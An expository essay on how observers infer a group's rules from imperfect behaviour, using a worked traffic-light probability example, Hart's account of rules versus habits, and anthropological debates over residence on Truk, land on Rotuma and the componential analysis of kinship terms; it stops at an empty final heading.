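# Inferring a group's rules from imperfect behaviour, and why the behaviour is not the rule

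## Rules, habits and mistakes

Inferring a group's norms means working out which rules its members follow by watching what they do. Anthropologists face this task when they arrive in an unfamiliar village, children when they learn to speak, and engineers when they build machines that have to behave acceptably among people. People seldom state their rules, and they often break them because they make mistakes, joke, or run into circumstances that nobody had in mind when the rule took shape. The observer therefore has to infer the rules from behaviour that doesn't always follow them. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether an inferred rule is a compact summary of the behaviour or a separate fact about the group.

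A *norm*, or rule, is a standard by which members of a group count an act as correct or incorrect. A *regularity* is a pattern in what people do, whether or not anyone treats departures from it as wrong. Everyday thinking mixes the two. In four studies, Bear and Knobe found that people's idea of what is normal combines the statistical average and the ideal. This is understandable, since norms typically appear as regularities that social pressure maintains, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes.

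The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave an influential account of the difference between habits and rules in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He compared a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men must bare their heads in church. Most people in each group conform most of the time. That is enough to make cinema-going a habit, and someone who stays at home has done nothing wrong. Where there is a rule, people criticise a man who keeps his hat on, and they generally accept his lapse as a good reason for the criticism. At least some of them also regard baring the head as a standard for the whole group, which Hart called the internal aspect of the rule. This attitude shows in criticism, self-criticism and words such as "ought" and "wrong", and a person can have it without feeling compelled to follow the rule. Hart did not say how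 many members must share it, but he allowed that a group can have a rule even if a minority breaks and rejects it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives two reasons to doubt the view, held by some authors, that norms are recurrent behaviour. First, a purely behavioural account cannot distinguish a shared rule of fairness from a shared habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Second, a norm can affect what people do even when nobody performs the act it requires. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone and avoided receiving gifts so that others would not expect them to share. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have missed the norm that explained why they hunted alone.

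### A red light and a thousand drivers

In an invented example, someone who has never read a traffic code watches 1,000 drivers reach a red light and records whether each one stops.

| Drivers | What happens | Relation to the rule "stop at red" |
|---|---|---|
| 880 | They stop | They follow it |
| 70 | They drive on through inattention | They break it by mistake |
| 20 | They drive on because police wave them through | Exception |
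| 10 | They drive on while acting in a film | Non-serious act |
| 20 | They drive on because the signal is stuck on red | Broken case |

Of the 120 drivers who went through the light, only 70 made a mistake. The stuck signal is a *broken case*, where people cannot apply the rule as usual. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), who study how robots might learn norms, discuss the stuck signal and the waving officer in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*. They argue that norms have implicit limits that competent people grasp, and that knowing the common exceptions is often part of knowing the norm. On this account, a driver who refuses to move when an officer waves him through has misunderstood the rule, even if he follows it literally.

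The film actors differ because they are performing a *non-serious act*, such as a joke, a quotation or a staged scene, which the person does not offer as an instance of following the rule. The idea owes much to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied how people do things, such as promising or marrying, by saying words. The review *Austin on speech acts* quotes his condition that the speaker must speak "seriously", and must not be joking or writing a poem. Friggieri (2014), in *Etiolations*, discusses a similar remark by Austin about actors in a play. A promise on stage does not commit the actor to anything, and by the same reasoning, running a red light in a staged scene is not evidence against the rule.

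Philosophers have called such uses of language parasitic because an audience can follow a staged promise only if it already understands the rules for real ones (Halion 1989). Jacques Derrida objected that nobody can sort uses of language into mutually exclusive normal and parasitic classes. Halion defends the distinction but grants that the two classes are not mutually exclusive in Austin's own work. The observer at the junction has a more practical problem, because the ten actors look exactly like ten careless drivers if the cameras are out of sight.

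To infer the rule or goal behind imperfect behaviour, the observer needs an *error model*, an assumption about how and how often the behaviour departs from it. A crude model treats everybody who drove on alike and puts the rate of departure at 12%. A finer one excludes the 50 drivers who were acting, facing a stuck signal or obeying the police, which leaves 70 lapses among 950 drivers, or about 7.4%. The observer can't work out the rule without some grasp of the errors, but also needs some grasp of the rule to decide which departures are errors.

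Linguists face the same circular problem with recorded speech. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated *competence*, what a speaker knows of the language, from *performance*, what the speaker says on a given occasion. People abandon sentences, lose track of what they were saying, and make slips. Linguists and children both have to infer a system of rules from this speech. For Chomsky, the speech was evidence about the system but could not be the subject matter of linguistics. He made the problem tractable by imagining an ideal speaker in a completely homogeneous community.

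In *Traditional view of language and grammar in indigenous societies*, a 2025 discussion on a linguists' mailing list, one contributor cautioned against looking for a single norm in a community, because speech varies between individuals and with style. The contributor still thought that linguists can detect errors by asking the speaker about an utterance the linguists did not expect. Counting utterances without questioning speakers does not provide this kind of evidence.

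### Why counting is not enough

Suppose the observer at the junction has only the totals. Collecting more data then does very little to reveal the rule. If 88% of drivers stop and they act independently, the standard error of the estimated stopping rate is √(0.88 × 0.12 / n), where n is the number of drivers. For 1,000 drivers this is about one percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 90%. For 100,000 drivers with the same stopping rate, the interval narrows to between 87.8% and 88.2%. The estimate becomes more precise but stays near 88%. Averaging helps when someone measures a table many times, because some measurements are too long and others too short, so the errors tend to cancel. It doesn't remove the drivers' errors, because a driver who ought to stop can err only by driving on.

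Now take two hypotheses about the junction:

- **Norm:** drivers must stop at red, and 12% of them depart from the rule for one reason or another.
- **Habit:** no rule exists, and drivers simply stop 88% of the time.

Under both hypotheses, the next driver has a 0.88 probability of stopping, and any particular sequence of n drivers in which k stop has probability 0.88ᵏ × 0.12ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The likelihood ratio between the hypotheses is therefore always 1, so an observer who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so, however many drivers they watch.

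A third hypothesis, that drivers must *not* stop at red and 88% of them break the rule, is absurd but fits just as well. This is *underdetermination*, where several rules or goals fit the same observations equally well. An assumption about error, such as that people keep their rules more often than they break them, excludes the absurd rule. The totals themselves provide no evidence for that assumption. Recording who was distracted doesn't help much either, since habits also lapse under distraction.

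### What reactions add

People also respond to what others do, and a *sanction* is a response that marks an act as approved or disapproved, such as a frown or a fine. Arnold and Scheutz draw on a distinction between a norm's "prevalence", which is how regularly people outwardly follow it, and its "demand", which is how it shapes decisions and leads a community to enforce it. Stopping rates measure only prevalence, whereas reprimands give evidence of demand. Some artificial agents learn a community's rules from sanctions such as reprimands.

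Suppose that under a norm a lapse draws a reprimand 30% of the time, and that under mere habit it does so 1% of the time, because somebody is occasionally just in a bad temper. The observer watches ten lapses and hears three reprimands. If each lapse is independent of the others, the probabilities are:

- **Norm:** 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.267
- **Habit:** 120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.000112

The factor of 120 is the number of ways to choose which three of the ten lapses drew reprimands. It cancels when one probability is divided by the other, leaving a ratio of about 2,400 to 1 in favour of the norm. Even an observer who first thought a habit 100 times more likely than a norm would now favour the norm by about 24 to 1. Without the reactions, even a million counts of the behaviour could not have distinguished the two.

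The result depends on the two assumed rates. If people shout at 10% of lapses even where no norm exists, the same three reprimands favour the norm by less than 5 to 1. If they shout equally often either way, the reprimands provide no evidence. The 10% rate is plausible because a shout may be a warning. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* recounts an objection to Hart based on a similar case. People generally stand back from the kerb before they cross a busy road, and they have good reason to, but no rule requires it. A passer-by might well shout at somebody who stepped too close.

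A lack of reprimands is just as hard to interpret without knowing the reprimand rates. On the original figures, ten lapses with no reprimand favour a habit over a norm by about 32 to 1. In a tolerant group that reprimands 5% of lapses under a norm, the same evidence favours a habit by only 1.5 to 1.

Tallying reprimands by circumstance could also help an observer begin to separate lapses from exceptions. At a rate of 30%, the 70 inattentive drivers should receive about 21 reprimands in total, while those whom the police waved through should receive hardly any. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that such tallies are enough, because a record of blame may not show why people enforced the norm in one case but not in another.

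### Whether the rule is more than the pattern

A sceptic can accept all of this arithmetic and still object that the observer has found only behaviour, since reprimands are behaviour too and "lapses often draw reprimands" is one more regularity. Hart addressed this position in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the next chapter of his book. He imagined an observer who records what people do and how they react to deviations, and learns to predict both. To this observer, a red light is a sign that the traffic will probably stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. Hart replied that the light gives drivers a reason to stop, and that they treat a violation as a reason for hostility as well as a basis for predicting it.

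He supported the reply with the example of a man who has a duty to report for military service but has bribed the police and stands no chance of being punished. Describing the man this way is not contradictory, so a statement of duty cannot just be a forecast of punishment. The argument is strong against that analysis, but it leaves open whether a richer description of behaviour, including what people would say and do in other circumstances, could capture the rule.

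The *limit view* holds that a norm is only what behaviour approaches as noise averages out or conditions improve. The raw figure of 88% is the wrong limit for a rule that requires everybody to stop, so a defender has to name better conditions, such as attentive drivers, working signals, and no police or film crew about. In the invented example, every driver who met those conditions stopped. The view assumes nothing beyond actual and possible behaviour, and it treats lapses much as a statistician treats noise. But its defenders have to choose the better conditions without relying on the rule itself. For example, they need an independent reason to class a waving policeman as interference rather than as part of the pattern.

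*Realism about norms* holds that a norm is a fact about the group distinct from any average or limit of its behaviour. A realist can say that a common mistake is still a mistake, and that the Ik had a norm of sharing even while they arranged their lives to avoid sharing. Some anthropologists have defended realism from their own fieldwork. Realists must explain what kind of fact a norm is. For rules of language, Zaar lists three candidates in *Language Norms*: physical phenomena, mental phenomena, and objective contents of thought that depend on no individual mind. He reports that linguists have reached no consensus. Hart located social rules in shared practice and the attitudes that go with it. Critics replied that duties can extend beyond what people practise, as duties to future generations seem to. Westra and Andrews, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, suggest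 that there may be norms that no individual mind represents, and that these emerge from recurrent patterns of interaction.

A realist and a defender of the limit view could stand at the same junction and agree on the odds of 2,400 to 1, but still disagree about what those odds concern. The question of how an observer can infer the rule from behaviour that often departs from it is therefore separate from the question of what makes it the group's rule.

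## Where couples live on Truk, and what kinship words mean

In the 1950s and 1960s, some American anthropologists tried to describe cultures much as linguists describe languages. Their approach was called, among other names, the new ethnography, cognitive anthropology and *ethnoscience*. They thought an ethnography, a description of one people, should state the group's code, meaning the rules its members use to act acceptably and to make sense of what others do. Charles Frake, a leading ethnoscientist, wrote that the ethnographer faces an endless variety of "messages", which include acts and objects as well as speech, and looks for the finite set of shared rules behind them. Appell (1973) quotes this definition in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*, a long critique of the movement.

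The ethnoscientists took their methods from the structural linguistics of the generation before Chomsky, but they held that their code, like Chomsky's competence, was distinct from the behaviour that gave evidence of it. If they were right, an anthropologist who reported only how often people did something would have left out the culture. The argument started over where married couples live.

### Two censuses on Truk

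Truk, now usually spelled Chuuk, is a group of islands in a lagoon in the western Pacific. In 1947 a team from Yale University went there as part of a research programme that the US Navy sponsored because it then governed the islands. The team worked on Romonum, which had 240 inhabitants on less than a third of a square mile. Its leader, George Murdock, took a census of every household and then traced the islanders' genealogies, marriages and changes of residence back to about 1800. Ward Goodenough, a graduate student on the team, stayed on after Murdock left and wrote up the results. Goodenough's *Property, Kin, and Community on Truk* (1951) describes residence as usually *matrilocal*, meaning that a couple lives with the wife's kin. A few couples were exceptions whose residence was *patrilocal*, meaning that they lived with the husband's father or his kin.

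The anthropologist J. L. Fischer also took a household census on Truk, but his classification of residence differed significantly from Goodenough's. In a 1956 article, Goodenough attributed the difference to the categories that anthropologists were using.

An invented household shows how the categories could cause such a difference. A young man brings his wife to live in his father's house. When the father married, he moved to land belonging to his wife's lineage, a group that traces descent through women. The young man belongs to his mother's lineage, so he is living with his father and also on his own lineage's land. An anthropologist who asks which parent the couple lives with will mark them as patrilocal. One who asks whose land they live on will class them with couples who live among the husband's kin on his mother's side. If 30 couples in 100 live like this, the first anthropologist's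 patrilocal figure will be 30 percentage points higher than the second's, even though both have correctly recorded who lives in each house. A larger census would make both figures more precise but would not reduce the difference.

Goodenough thought the two sets of figures came from using the wrong kind of concept. To compare many societies, anthropologists need categories that don't depend on any one of them. But he argued that it was a fallacy to sort the choices of individual Trukese with those categories, because the Trukese choose by criteria from their own culture. Describing one people therefore required different concepts from comparing many.

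The linguist Kenneth Pike had already drawn a similar contrast between "etic" and "emic" descriptions. He took the words from phonetics, which classifies speech sounds for all languages, and phonemics, which classifies the sounds that distinguish words within one language. English speakers pronounce the *p* of "pin" with a puff of air and the *p* of "spin" without it. The difference is phonetic but not phonemic, because no two English words differ only in that puff of air. Similarly, "patrilocal" might mark a difference that an outsider can see but that nobody on Truk takes into account.

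Appell thought the ethnoscientists had misused this analogy. Phonetic notation gives a linguist a way into an unfamiliar language, since the linguist writes down every sound first and then works out which differences matter. The ethnoscientists said the categories of comparative anthropology gave them no such starting point. Appell also saw a paradox in the stricter versions of their position, because it is hard to see how anyone could describe a system without reference to any other. Fischer returned to the classification of residence in a 1958 paper, and by 1964 Goodenough had moderated his view and treated describing single societies and building general models as related tasks. In 1973 Appell still knew of no full-scale attempt to explain the discrepancy within standard anthropological theory.

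Goodenough then distinguished the order of observed events in a community from the order of ideas in its members' minds, and held that an observer could see the statistical pattern in the events without knowing any of the ideas. Appell (1980), in *Epistemological Issues in Anthropological Inquiry*, called this an overstatement, since many philosophers of science would say that nobody can classify human behaviour without some guess about what people intend. Goodenough's own explanation of the two censuses supports the objection, because if the percentages depend on what the census-taker thinks a couple chose, the pattern isn't free of assumptions about ideas. The observer at the red light had the same trouble deciding which departures were errors, but on Truk it arose earlier, in deciding what to count.

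### What a newcomer would need to know

The Navy wanted reports its administrators could use, for example to settle land disputes in a way the islanders would consider just. Goodenough pointed out that no book of precedents could cover every dispute, because two situations are rarely identical. An administrator needed the principles by which the Trukese themselves classified transactions and assigned rights. He compared describing these principles to writing a grammar from which a reader could learn to speak.

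From this, Goodenough argued against treating averages as rules. A man who plans to marry a Trukese woman in Trukese fashion may read that residence is usually matrilocal with a few patrilocal exceptions, but he still won't know whether he and his wife should live with her people or his. Goodenough concluded that statistical means and modes describe a situation at one time but "do not state the cultural rules whose application results in that situation".

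In later papers, Goodenough and Frake turned the point about newcomers into a general standard. *Land, Activity Systems, and Decision-making Models in Rotuma* (Howard, 1963) reports Goodenough's 1957 proposal that an ideal description would contain what one would have to know to act appropriately in given circumstances. Frake took this up in 1962 and asked for descriptions that state what a person must know to produce acceptable acts and utterances. In 1964 he made explicit that the ethnographer states what members of the group would judge appropriate in a situation, and does not predict what anyone will do in it.

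This formulation supports much of the realist's position. A man who knowingly breaks a rule does not refute the ethnographer's description of it, as long as the others judge that he has acted wrongly. Even a million correct predictions of behaviour would not establish the rule, since they might describe only a habit. The description has to match how people judge behaviour, and those judgements could stay the same while the behaviour changed.

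The argument from the newcomer works against a bare average, but a defender of statistics could offer a more detailed table that shows where couples live when the wife's kin are short of land, when the husband is an eldest son, and so on. If the table were detailed enough, the newcomer could find his own case and do what nearly everyone in that position does, without needing a statement of any rule. The table still would not show which departures people would forgive, ignore or laugh at, so he would also need to know about their reactions.

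In a 1970 passage that Appell quotes, the anthropologist Paul Kay explained how both kinds of evidence could test a description. The weaker test is whether the rules correctly predict which acts people will judge appropriate. The stronger test is whether they predict the acts themselves, which requires facts that the rules do not contain. In an example Kay imagined, part of the rule is that a couple should live with the husband's matri-sib (a large group of kin through women) if the sib holds territory in one place and owns uncultivated land. To predict where a particular man will live, the investigator has to find out which sib he belongs to, where it is and whether it has uncultivated land.

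The percentage of couples living with the husband's people can change while the rule stays the same, as some invented figures show. Suppose that couples who do not meet Kay's conditions live with the wife's people. Half the husbands belong to a sib with its own territory, and 40% of those have a sib with spare land. The share of couples living with the husband's people is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. A generation later, half the husbands still belong to a sib with its own territory, but the population has fallen and 80% of those have a sib with spare land. The share rises to 40% although everybody has followed the same rule, so someone who identified the rule with the percentage would wrongly conclude that the rule had changed.

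The first 20% could also have come from a different rule, such as that only the youngest son stays with his own people. An investigator could not tell the two rules apart from a single census, but might with a second, because more spare land would not directly change the number of youngest sons. Kay reported that investigators had successfully predicted several distributions of economic and demographic data by combining rules with outside facts. So even on Frake's account, behaviour can be evidence about a rule if the investigator knows enough about the circumstances.

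### Learning from mistakes, including the observer's own

On Truk, Goodenough had three sources: what people told him about their rules, what they had done, and how they reacted to him. The team regularly checked people's stated rules against the behaviour of named individuals in the genealogies. According to Murdock's foreword, this let them correct and refine the statements and find the circumstances in which exceptions or alternative norms applied.

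Goodenough learned most about how extended families were organised by taking part himself. Towards the end of his stay he became the "brother" of a man about his own age and tried to behave as a brother should. He followed the rules people had given him, but they often reacted quite differently from how those rules had led him to expect. He concluded that many of the stated rules were inaccurate generalisations or rough rules of thumb. He admitted he had made a fool of himself more than once, but thought his blunders had cleared up misconceptions that no amount of interviewing would have removed.

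These blunders have an advantage over the reprimands at the red light. Goodenough could act on his best guess at the rule and see whether people accepted the result, while an observer who only watches has to wait for a lapse and then guess whether it was one. His evidence was still imperfect, since people may excuse a foreigner for things they would hold against a neighbour, or laugh at his accent rather than his mistake. But it showed that a rule members sincerely state may not be the one they judge by.

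Goodenough's way of fitting the rules to the records is more open to criticism. Wherever possible, he worded each rule and its conditions so that none of the available information contradicted it, and he changed any generalisation that failed to account for a known case. An observer at the junction who worked this way would have to keep adding conditions to "everyone stops at red", perhaps that people over fifty in blue cars may drive on, until the rule fitted all 70 inattentive drivers. The method has no error model unless the observer has an independent reason to treat an act as a mistake. Goodenough had such a reason where he knew how people had reacted, but he is much less likely to have had one for a change of residence a century earlier that was recorded only in a genealogy.

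New cases would reveal this kind of overfitting, because conditions invented to excuse old lapses would fail to predict new judgements. Goodenough knew his account needed testing and tried to phrase it so that later fieldworkers on Truk could do this. He acknowledged that he had reached a large proportion of his conclusions after leaving the islands and had not been able to check them against new data.

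### Society as the outcome of many choices

Other anthropologists doubted that there was a code to find. Edmund Leach suggested in 1960 that it can be better to treat a society's structure as the "statistical outcome of multiple individual choices" than as something that mirrors its rules directly. Murdock, who had supervised Goodenough's work on Truk, endorsed the suggestion. According to Howard, Murdock thought that people who spoke of structural rules exerting pressure on individuals were treating an abstraction as a thing. If social structure results from many people's choices, an anthropologist can explain it with ordinary psychology and what is known about cultural change.

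This is close to the limit view of norms, except that Leach and Murdock identified structure with the outcome of people's actual choices, not with what they would choose in better conditions. Marshall Sahlins took the opposite side and accused Murdock of looking at social structure from the inside out. He wanted anthropologists to begin with the relations between political groups and the ideology those groups professed.

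Rodney Needham held that the Purum, a people of about 300 in four villages in Manipur in north-eastern India, followed a prescribed pattern in which some descent groups always gave wives to certain others and never took wives from them. Charles Ackerman tested this claim against marriages recorded in an earlier study. According to a summary in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1964*, a collection of abstracts, he applied several statistical tests and found no tendency for groups to avoid exchanging women directly. He also argued that Purum words for prospective spouses were insufficient or contradictory as evidence for Needham's rule.

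Needham could have answered the first point as a realist, by saying that a rule may exist even if people break it. That answer is harder to defend when the records contain no trace of the rule. If the Purum married as if the rule did not exist, its defender needs other evidence, such as criticism of the couples who broke it, and the kinship words were supposed to supply part of that evidence. But failing to find a tendency proves less than finding an opposite one, because four small villages produce few marriages and a weak preference could easily go undetected.

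The evidence for an ideal was better among the Mescalero Apache of New Mexico, but people ignored the ideal in practice. Ruth Boyer studied 198 families there between 1958 and 1960. Many people said that a couple should set up a household away from both sets of parents. But according to Public Anthropology's summary of her paper, families clustered with their kin, if necessary in an adjacent barn or chicken coop, while government-built houses on the outskirts of the reservation stood empty. A count of households would suggest that the Mescalero had a rule in favour of living near kin, and interviews would suggest the reverse. Frake's question of how other Mescalero would judge a couple who moved to one of the empty houses, and a couple who stayed, is a better guide than either.

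### Land on Rotuma

Alan Howard tried to bring the two sides together in a study of Rotuma, a Polynesian island north of Fiji where he did fieldwork in 1960. He thought that statistical models explained too little, and that models of ideal behaviour left out too much of what people do. Like Goodenough, he wanted a description that would tell a reader how to act, but he also wanted it to predict how Rotumans would act. So he wrote two descriptions, one of the ideal that people stated and one of the considerations that seemed to determine what they did.

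Howard introduced the difference with a feast that parents give for a child who has come home from a long holiday or taken first communion. The father is supposed to kill a pig and cook it in an earth oven, while the mother cooks the food that does not go into the oven. The child is supposed to do no work, eat first and receive the pig's head. Howard called this model ideal because he thought virtually all Rotumans would agree that it is how things should be done. To find out how they actually conduct such a feast, he said, an investigator would have to observe several and work out which principles best fitted what happened.

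Howard's main comparison was about land. In the ideal model, every Rotuman has rights in the house sites of his or her eight great-grandparents and in the farmland that goes with them. Howard calls the people who share descent from the holder of a site a *kainaga*, after the Rotuman word for kind or class. One person, the *pure*, lives on the site, acts as steward of the land, and must let any member of the kainaga use it. When he dies, the kainaga should meet and choose its senior male as successor.

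Rotumans did not generally use land in this way. If someone wanted a plot to grow food, the steward usually lent it freely, to friends and neighbours as readily as to relatives, because he had more than he could plant and earned prestige by being generous. But he gave away coconuts for copra, the dried flesh that Rotumans sold for cash, only for a good reason. He considered how close the applicant was to him socially, how badly the applicant needed money, what favours either of them owed, and which of them was richer. The applicant also had to ask humbly, even if the steward was in his debt, and anyone who made a demand could expect a refusal. Howard compared this to a game of strategy, in which a steward might avoid incurring obligations to a person he suspected of wanting copra. People seldom based their requests on an ancestor's rights in the land, which is the ground the ideal model provides.

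Succession departed from the ideal in a different way. Where land belonged to a kainaga, the senior member of the dead steward's household usually took over, often without a meeting, unless someone challenged him. If someone did, a plausible genealogy only qualified a person to compete. The rivals then tried to persuade the community that they needed the land more and were better people, so they had to press their claims while appearing humble and generous.

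People still used the ideal to make and defend claims, even when it did not settle the result. A claimant with no genealogy could not enter the contest, and one who lost might acknowledge the winner's priority in the hope of keeping a recognised claim of his own. The Ik similarly arranged their hunting around a norm of sharing that they avoided fulfilling.

Much of the practical side of Howard's predictive model is also normative. A steward who refuses an arrogant applicant is punishing a breach of etiquette, and a rich man who turns down a reasonable request finds it hard to defend himself. The contrast Howard found on Rotuma was less between rules and behaviour than between the rules people recite and the larger, messier set of standards by which they judge one another, along with a good deal of self-interest.

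Howard's land court records show how a tally can mislead an observer who doesn't know its circumstances, because the number of cases depended on the officials as well as on how much Rotumans disagreed about land. The court heard 109 demands for the use of land between 1881 and 1960, and 98 of them came between 1918 and 1920. Howard could not be certain why, but there were signs that an official had interpreted the law in a way that encouraged people to demand copra on the basis of kainaga membership. Cases of all kinds also became rarer when Rotumans replaced Europeans as District Officer. The average fell from 22.9 a year between 1936 and 1944 to 6.75 under the first Rotuman officer, and his successor heard four cases and then stopped convening the court. Disputes continued, and some fifteen that arose from 1954 onwards were still waiting in 1960.

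Howard left out the counts of decisions that people actually made, so a reader cannot check how often the predictive model would have been right, or whether it would have done better than simply guessing that the senior person in the household takes over. He omitted the counts partly for brevity and partly because he had not finished analysing them. He wrote that the information he had analysed supported his conclusions.

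The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made the more general criticism that the rule in such models may be the observer's construction. An anthropologist notices that people act in a regular way, writes down a rule that would produce the regularity, and then assumes that the people were following it. On Rotuma, this criticism partly applies to the predictive model, because Howard chose the principles that best fitted what he had seen. It applies less to the ideal model, which Rotumans stated themselves, although they did so in answer to the kind of question that anthropologists ask.

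Goodenough's fieldwork on Truk offers a way to test the charge that an observer has made up the groups he describes. Goodenough reported a type of kin group that the Trukese had no name for, and he called it the subsib. He had come across it through his adopted brother. When he visited other islands to check his findings, people sent him to members of his brother's subsib and of the subsib of his brother's wife. Although the term was his, his hosts were already using the distinction to decide where a visitor belonged.

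### What "uncle" means

Kinship words were a more manageable problem for the ethnoscientists than residence or land. The words are few, any speaker can say whether one is correct, and anthropologists already had a notation for the relations they cover. The ethnoscientists developed a method called *componential analysis*, in which the analyst lists the relatives a word applies to, then looks for a small set of features that all of them share and that no other relative has in full.

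In his encyclopedia article *Componential Analysis*, Goodenough analyses the English word "uncle". The word covers a parent's brother or half-brother, and the husband of a parent's sister or half-sister. Counting the mother's and father's sides separately, that makes eight relations, which he reduces to five features. An uncle is male, is two degrees of genealogical distance away, belongs to a senior generation and is not in the direct line of descent. Any link by marriage must also be in the senior generation. To check the analysis, Goodenough changes one feature at a time and asks which word becomes correct.

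| Feature that changes | Word that becomes correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | Aunt |
| Genealogical distance | Great-uncle |
| Outside the direct line | Grandfather |
| Senior generation | Nephew |
| Generation of the marriage link | Wife's uncle or husband's uncle |

This check relies on the kind of judgements that Frake thought an ethnographer should describe. A speaker who is asked about a father's sister will reject "uncle" and offer "aunt", and the analysis depends on that judgement, not on how often people call their uncles "uncle" instead of using first names. The analysis also holds if a child calls a family friend "uncle", provided speakers agree that he isn't really one.

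However, kinship words do not directly record how relatives behave. Appell describes Richard Diebold's study of a community where some households had adopted a new form of family. Most of these families used words that separated relatives in the direct line from the others, but a few still used the older words, which merged some direct-line relatives with others. Diebold concluded that behaviour may change first and the words later. An observer who inferred family life from the vocabulary alone would describe those few families as they used to be.

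### Three analyses of four words

Even if speakers agree about every use of every word, an analyst may not be able to tell which features they are using. For example, the English words father, mother, son and daughter can be divided into two pairs in three ways.

- **By sex:** father and son, as against mother and daughter.
- **By generation:** father and mother, as against son and daughter.
- **Crosswise:** father and daughter, as against mother and son.

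Any two of these divisions are enough to tell all four words apart. A male relative of the older generation must be the father. So must a male relative in the father-and-daughter pair, or a relative of the older generation in that pair. All three analyses give the right word, and only that word, for every relative, so no record of correct usage can favour one of them over the others. The same underdetermination arises when observers infer goals from choices.

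The number of possible analyses grows quickly with the number of words. If an analyst uses as few yes-or-no features as possible, k features can distinguish 2ᵏ words, and the words can be assigned to the combinations of answers in (2ᵏ)! ways. Many of these assignments differ only in the order of the features or in which answer counts as "yes", and dividing by k! × 2ᵏ removes the duplicates. This leaves 24 / 8 = 3 analyses for four words, 40,320 / 48 = 840 for eight, and more than 54 billion for sixteen. All of them fit the usage perfectly, though most would look bizarre to anybody.

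Robbins Burling confronted the ethnoscientists with this problem in 1964. He asked in the title of an article whether componential analysis was "God's truth or hocus-pocus", that is, whether the analyst had discovered a structure that was already there or had imposed one. According to Appell, practitioners had claimed that their analyses represented the real cognitive world of the people they studied. Burling pointed out that the same data could be ordered in several ways. After that, anyone who claimed that an analysis was psychologically real had to use additional methods to establish it. Burling favoured behaviour as the main subject of ethnography because it was difficult to find out what informants had in mind. Dell Hymes and Frake published replies, and in June 1964 the Wenner-Gren Foundation sponsored a conference on componential analysis where psychological reality was one of the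 subjects.

The kinship words of Moala, an island in Fiji, seem to depend on a feature like the crosswise pairing. This makes it hard to answer Burling by throwing out every analysis that looks like a trick because it uses features less obvious than sex and generation. Goodenough analysed a list that Sahlins had published, in which twelve terms covered every possible relative. Anthropologists had usually explained such systems by a division of society into two intermarrying halves, or by a rule that people should marry certain cousins. Moala had no such halves, and it prohibited marriage with a close cousin of the relevant kind.

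Goodenough found that he could separate the terms by counting certain links in the chain of relatives between two people. In every generation of the chain except the youngest, each pair of blood relatives who stand side by side adds one to the count if they are a man and a woman. Marriages in the youngest generation also add to the count, though the examples below contain none.

| Relative | Pairs of different sex | Count | Moalan term |
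|---|---|---|---|
| Father's brother | None | 0, even | *tamaqu*, also used for father |
| Mother's brother | Mother and her brother | 1, odd | *vugoqu* |
| Mother's mother's brother's son | Grandmother and her brother; mother and her cousin | 2, even | *tamaqu* |

An English speaker would hardly expect the last of these men to share a term with one's father, but by this arithmetic he does. Moalans would not need to count along the whole chain. Two people with a relative in common can combine what they already know. An even relative of an even relative is even, as is an odd relative of an odd one, and the mixed combinations are odd. Odd and even numbers add in the same way. The crosswise pairing of the four English words also follows this rule, since it depends on whether sex and generation differ together or separately.

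*Componential Analysis* presents the odd-and-even pattern as maintaining the system conceptually. The list from Moala suggests another possibility. In it, for example, the husband of any *tinaqu* (mother) is a *tamaqu*, and all sons of any *tamaqu* or *tinaqu* are brothers. A child could learn a few dozen connections like these from relatives and arrive at the right terms without any idea of odd and even. The article allows that several models may fit a set of terms, and leaves open which of them, if any, gives the people who use the terms their feel for how things work.

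Evidence other than correct usage could help decide between the three analyses. Anthony Wallace and John Atkins had already asked in 1960 how far such analyses reflected how people organise things in their minds. An experimenter might show a speaker the words father, mother and son and ask which two are least alike. If speakers judge likeness by the features they use for sorting, two words that differ in both features should seem less alike than two that differ in one, so the three analyses predict different answers.

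| Features the speaker uses | Pair that should seem least alike |
|---|---|
| Sex and generation | Mother and son |
| Sex and the crosswise pairing | Father and mother |
| Generation and the crosswise pairing | Father and son |

The test needs its own assumption about error, because people do not always answer such questions by the features that define the words. Somebody might consider mothers and sons close because they are fond of one another. *Componential Analysis* separates such associations from the criteria for using a word. People associate chill and rain with a cloudy sky, for example, but neither is part of what makes it cloudy. The experimenter would have to ask about many sets of words and hope that such associations did not all bias the answers in the same direction.

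Suppose the experiment worked and showed that half the speakers used one analysis and half used another. This would cast doubt on the idea of a shared code, even though nobody had ever misunderstood the word "father". Appell reports that David Aberle had anticipated the problem in 1960. Linguists of the time assumed, roughly, that one speaker's version of a language had the same structure as the language itself, and ethnoscientists extended this assumption to culture. Aberle distinguished sharing a system from participating in one. People can use the same words with one another successfully while sorting relatives by different criteria, much as two people can get the same answer to a sum by different methods. How much members of a group do share is then a question for research, and later anthropologists developed statistical methods for pooling the answers of informants who disagree.

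Burling's argument is less damaging to realism about norms than it was to the ethnoscientists' psychology. The three analyses differ on what goes on in a speaker's head, but according to all three it is a mistake to call one's mother "father". A realist who thinks the norm is the group's standard of correctness can accept all three as descriptions of it, but one who thinks it is a mental rule has to say which rule.

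The agreement holds only for familiar cases. Suppose a child's aunt has lived with a man for thirty years without marrying him. One analyst defines an uncle by marriage as the husband of a parent's sister, and another defines him as her long-term male partner. Both definitions fit all eight relations on Goodenough's list, but only the second includes this man. The family itself may have had no settled view until the child called him "uncle" and nobody corrected her.

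## Adding numbers: can facts about behaviour fix the rule?

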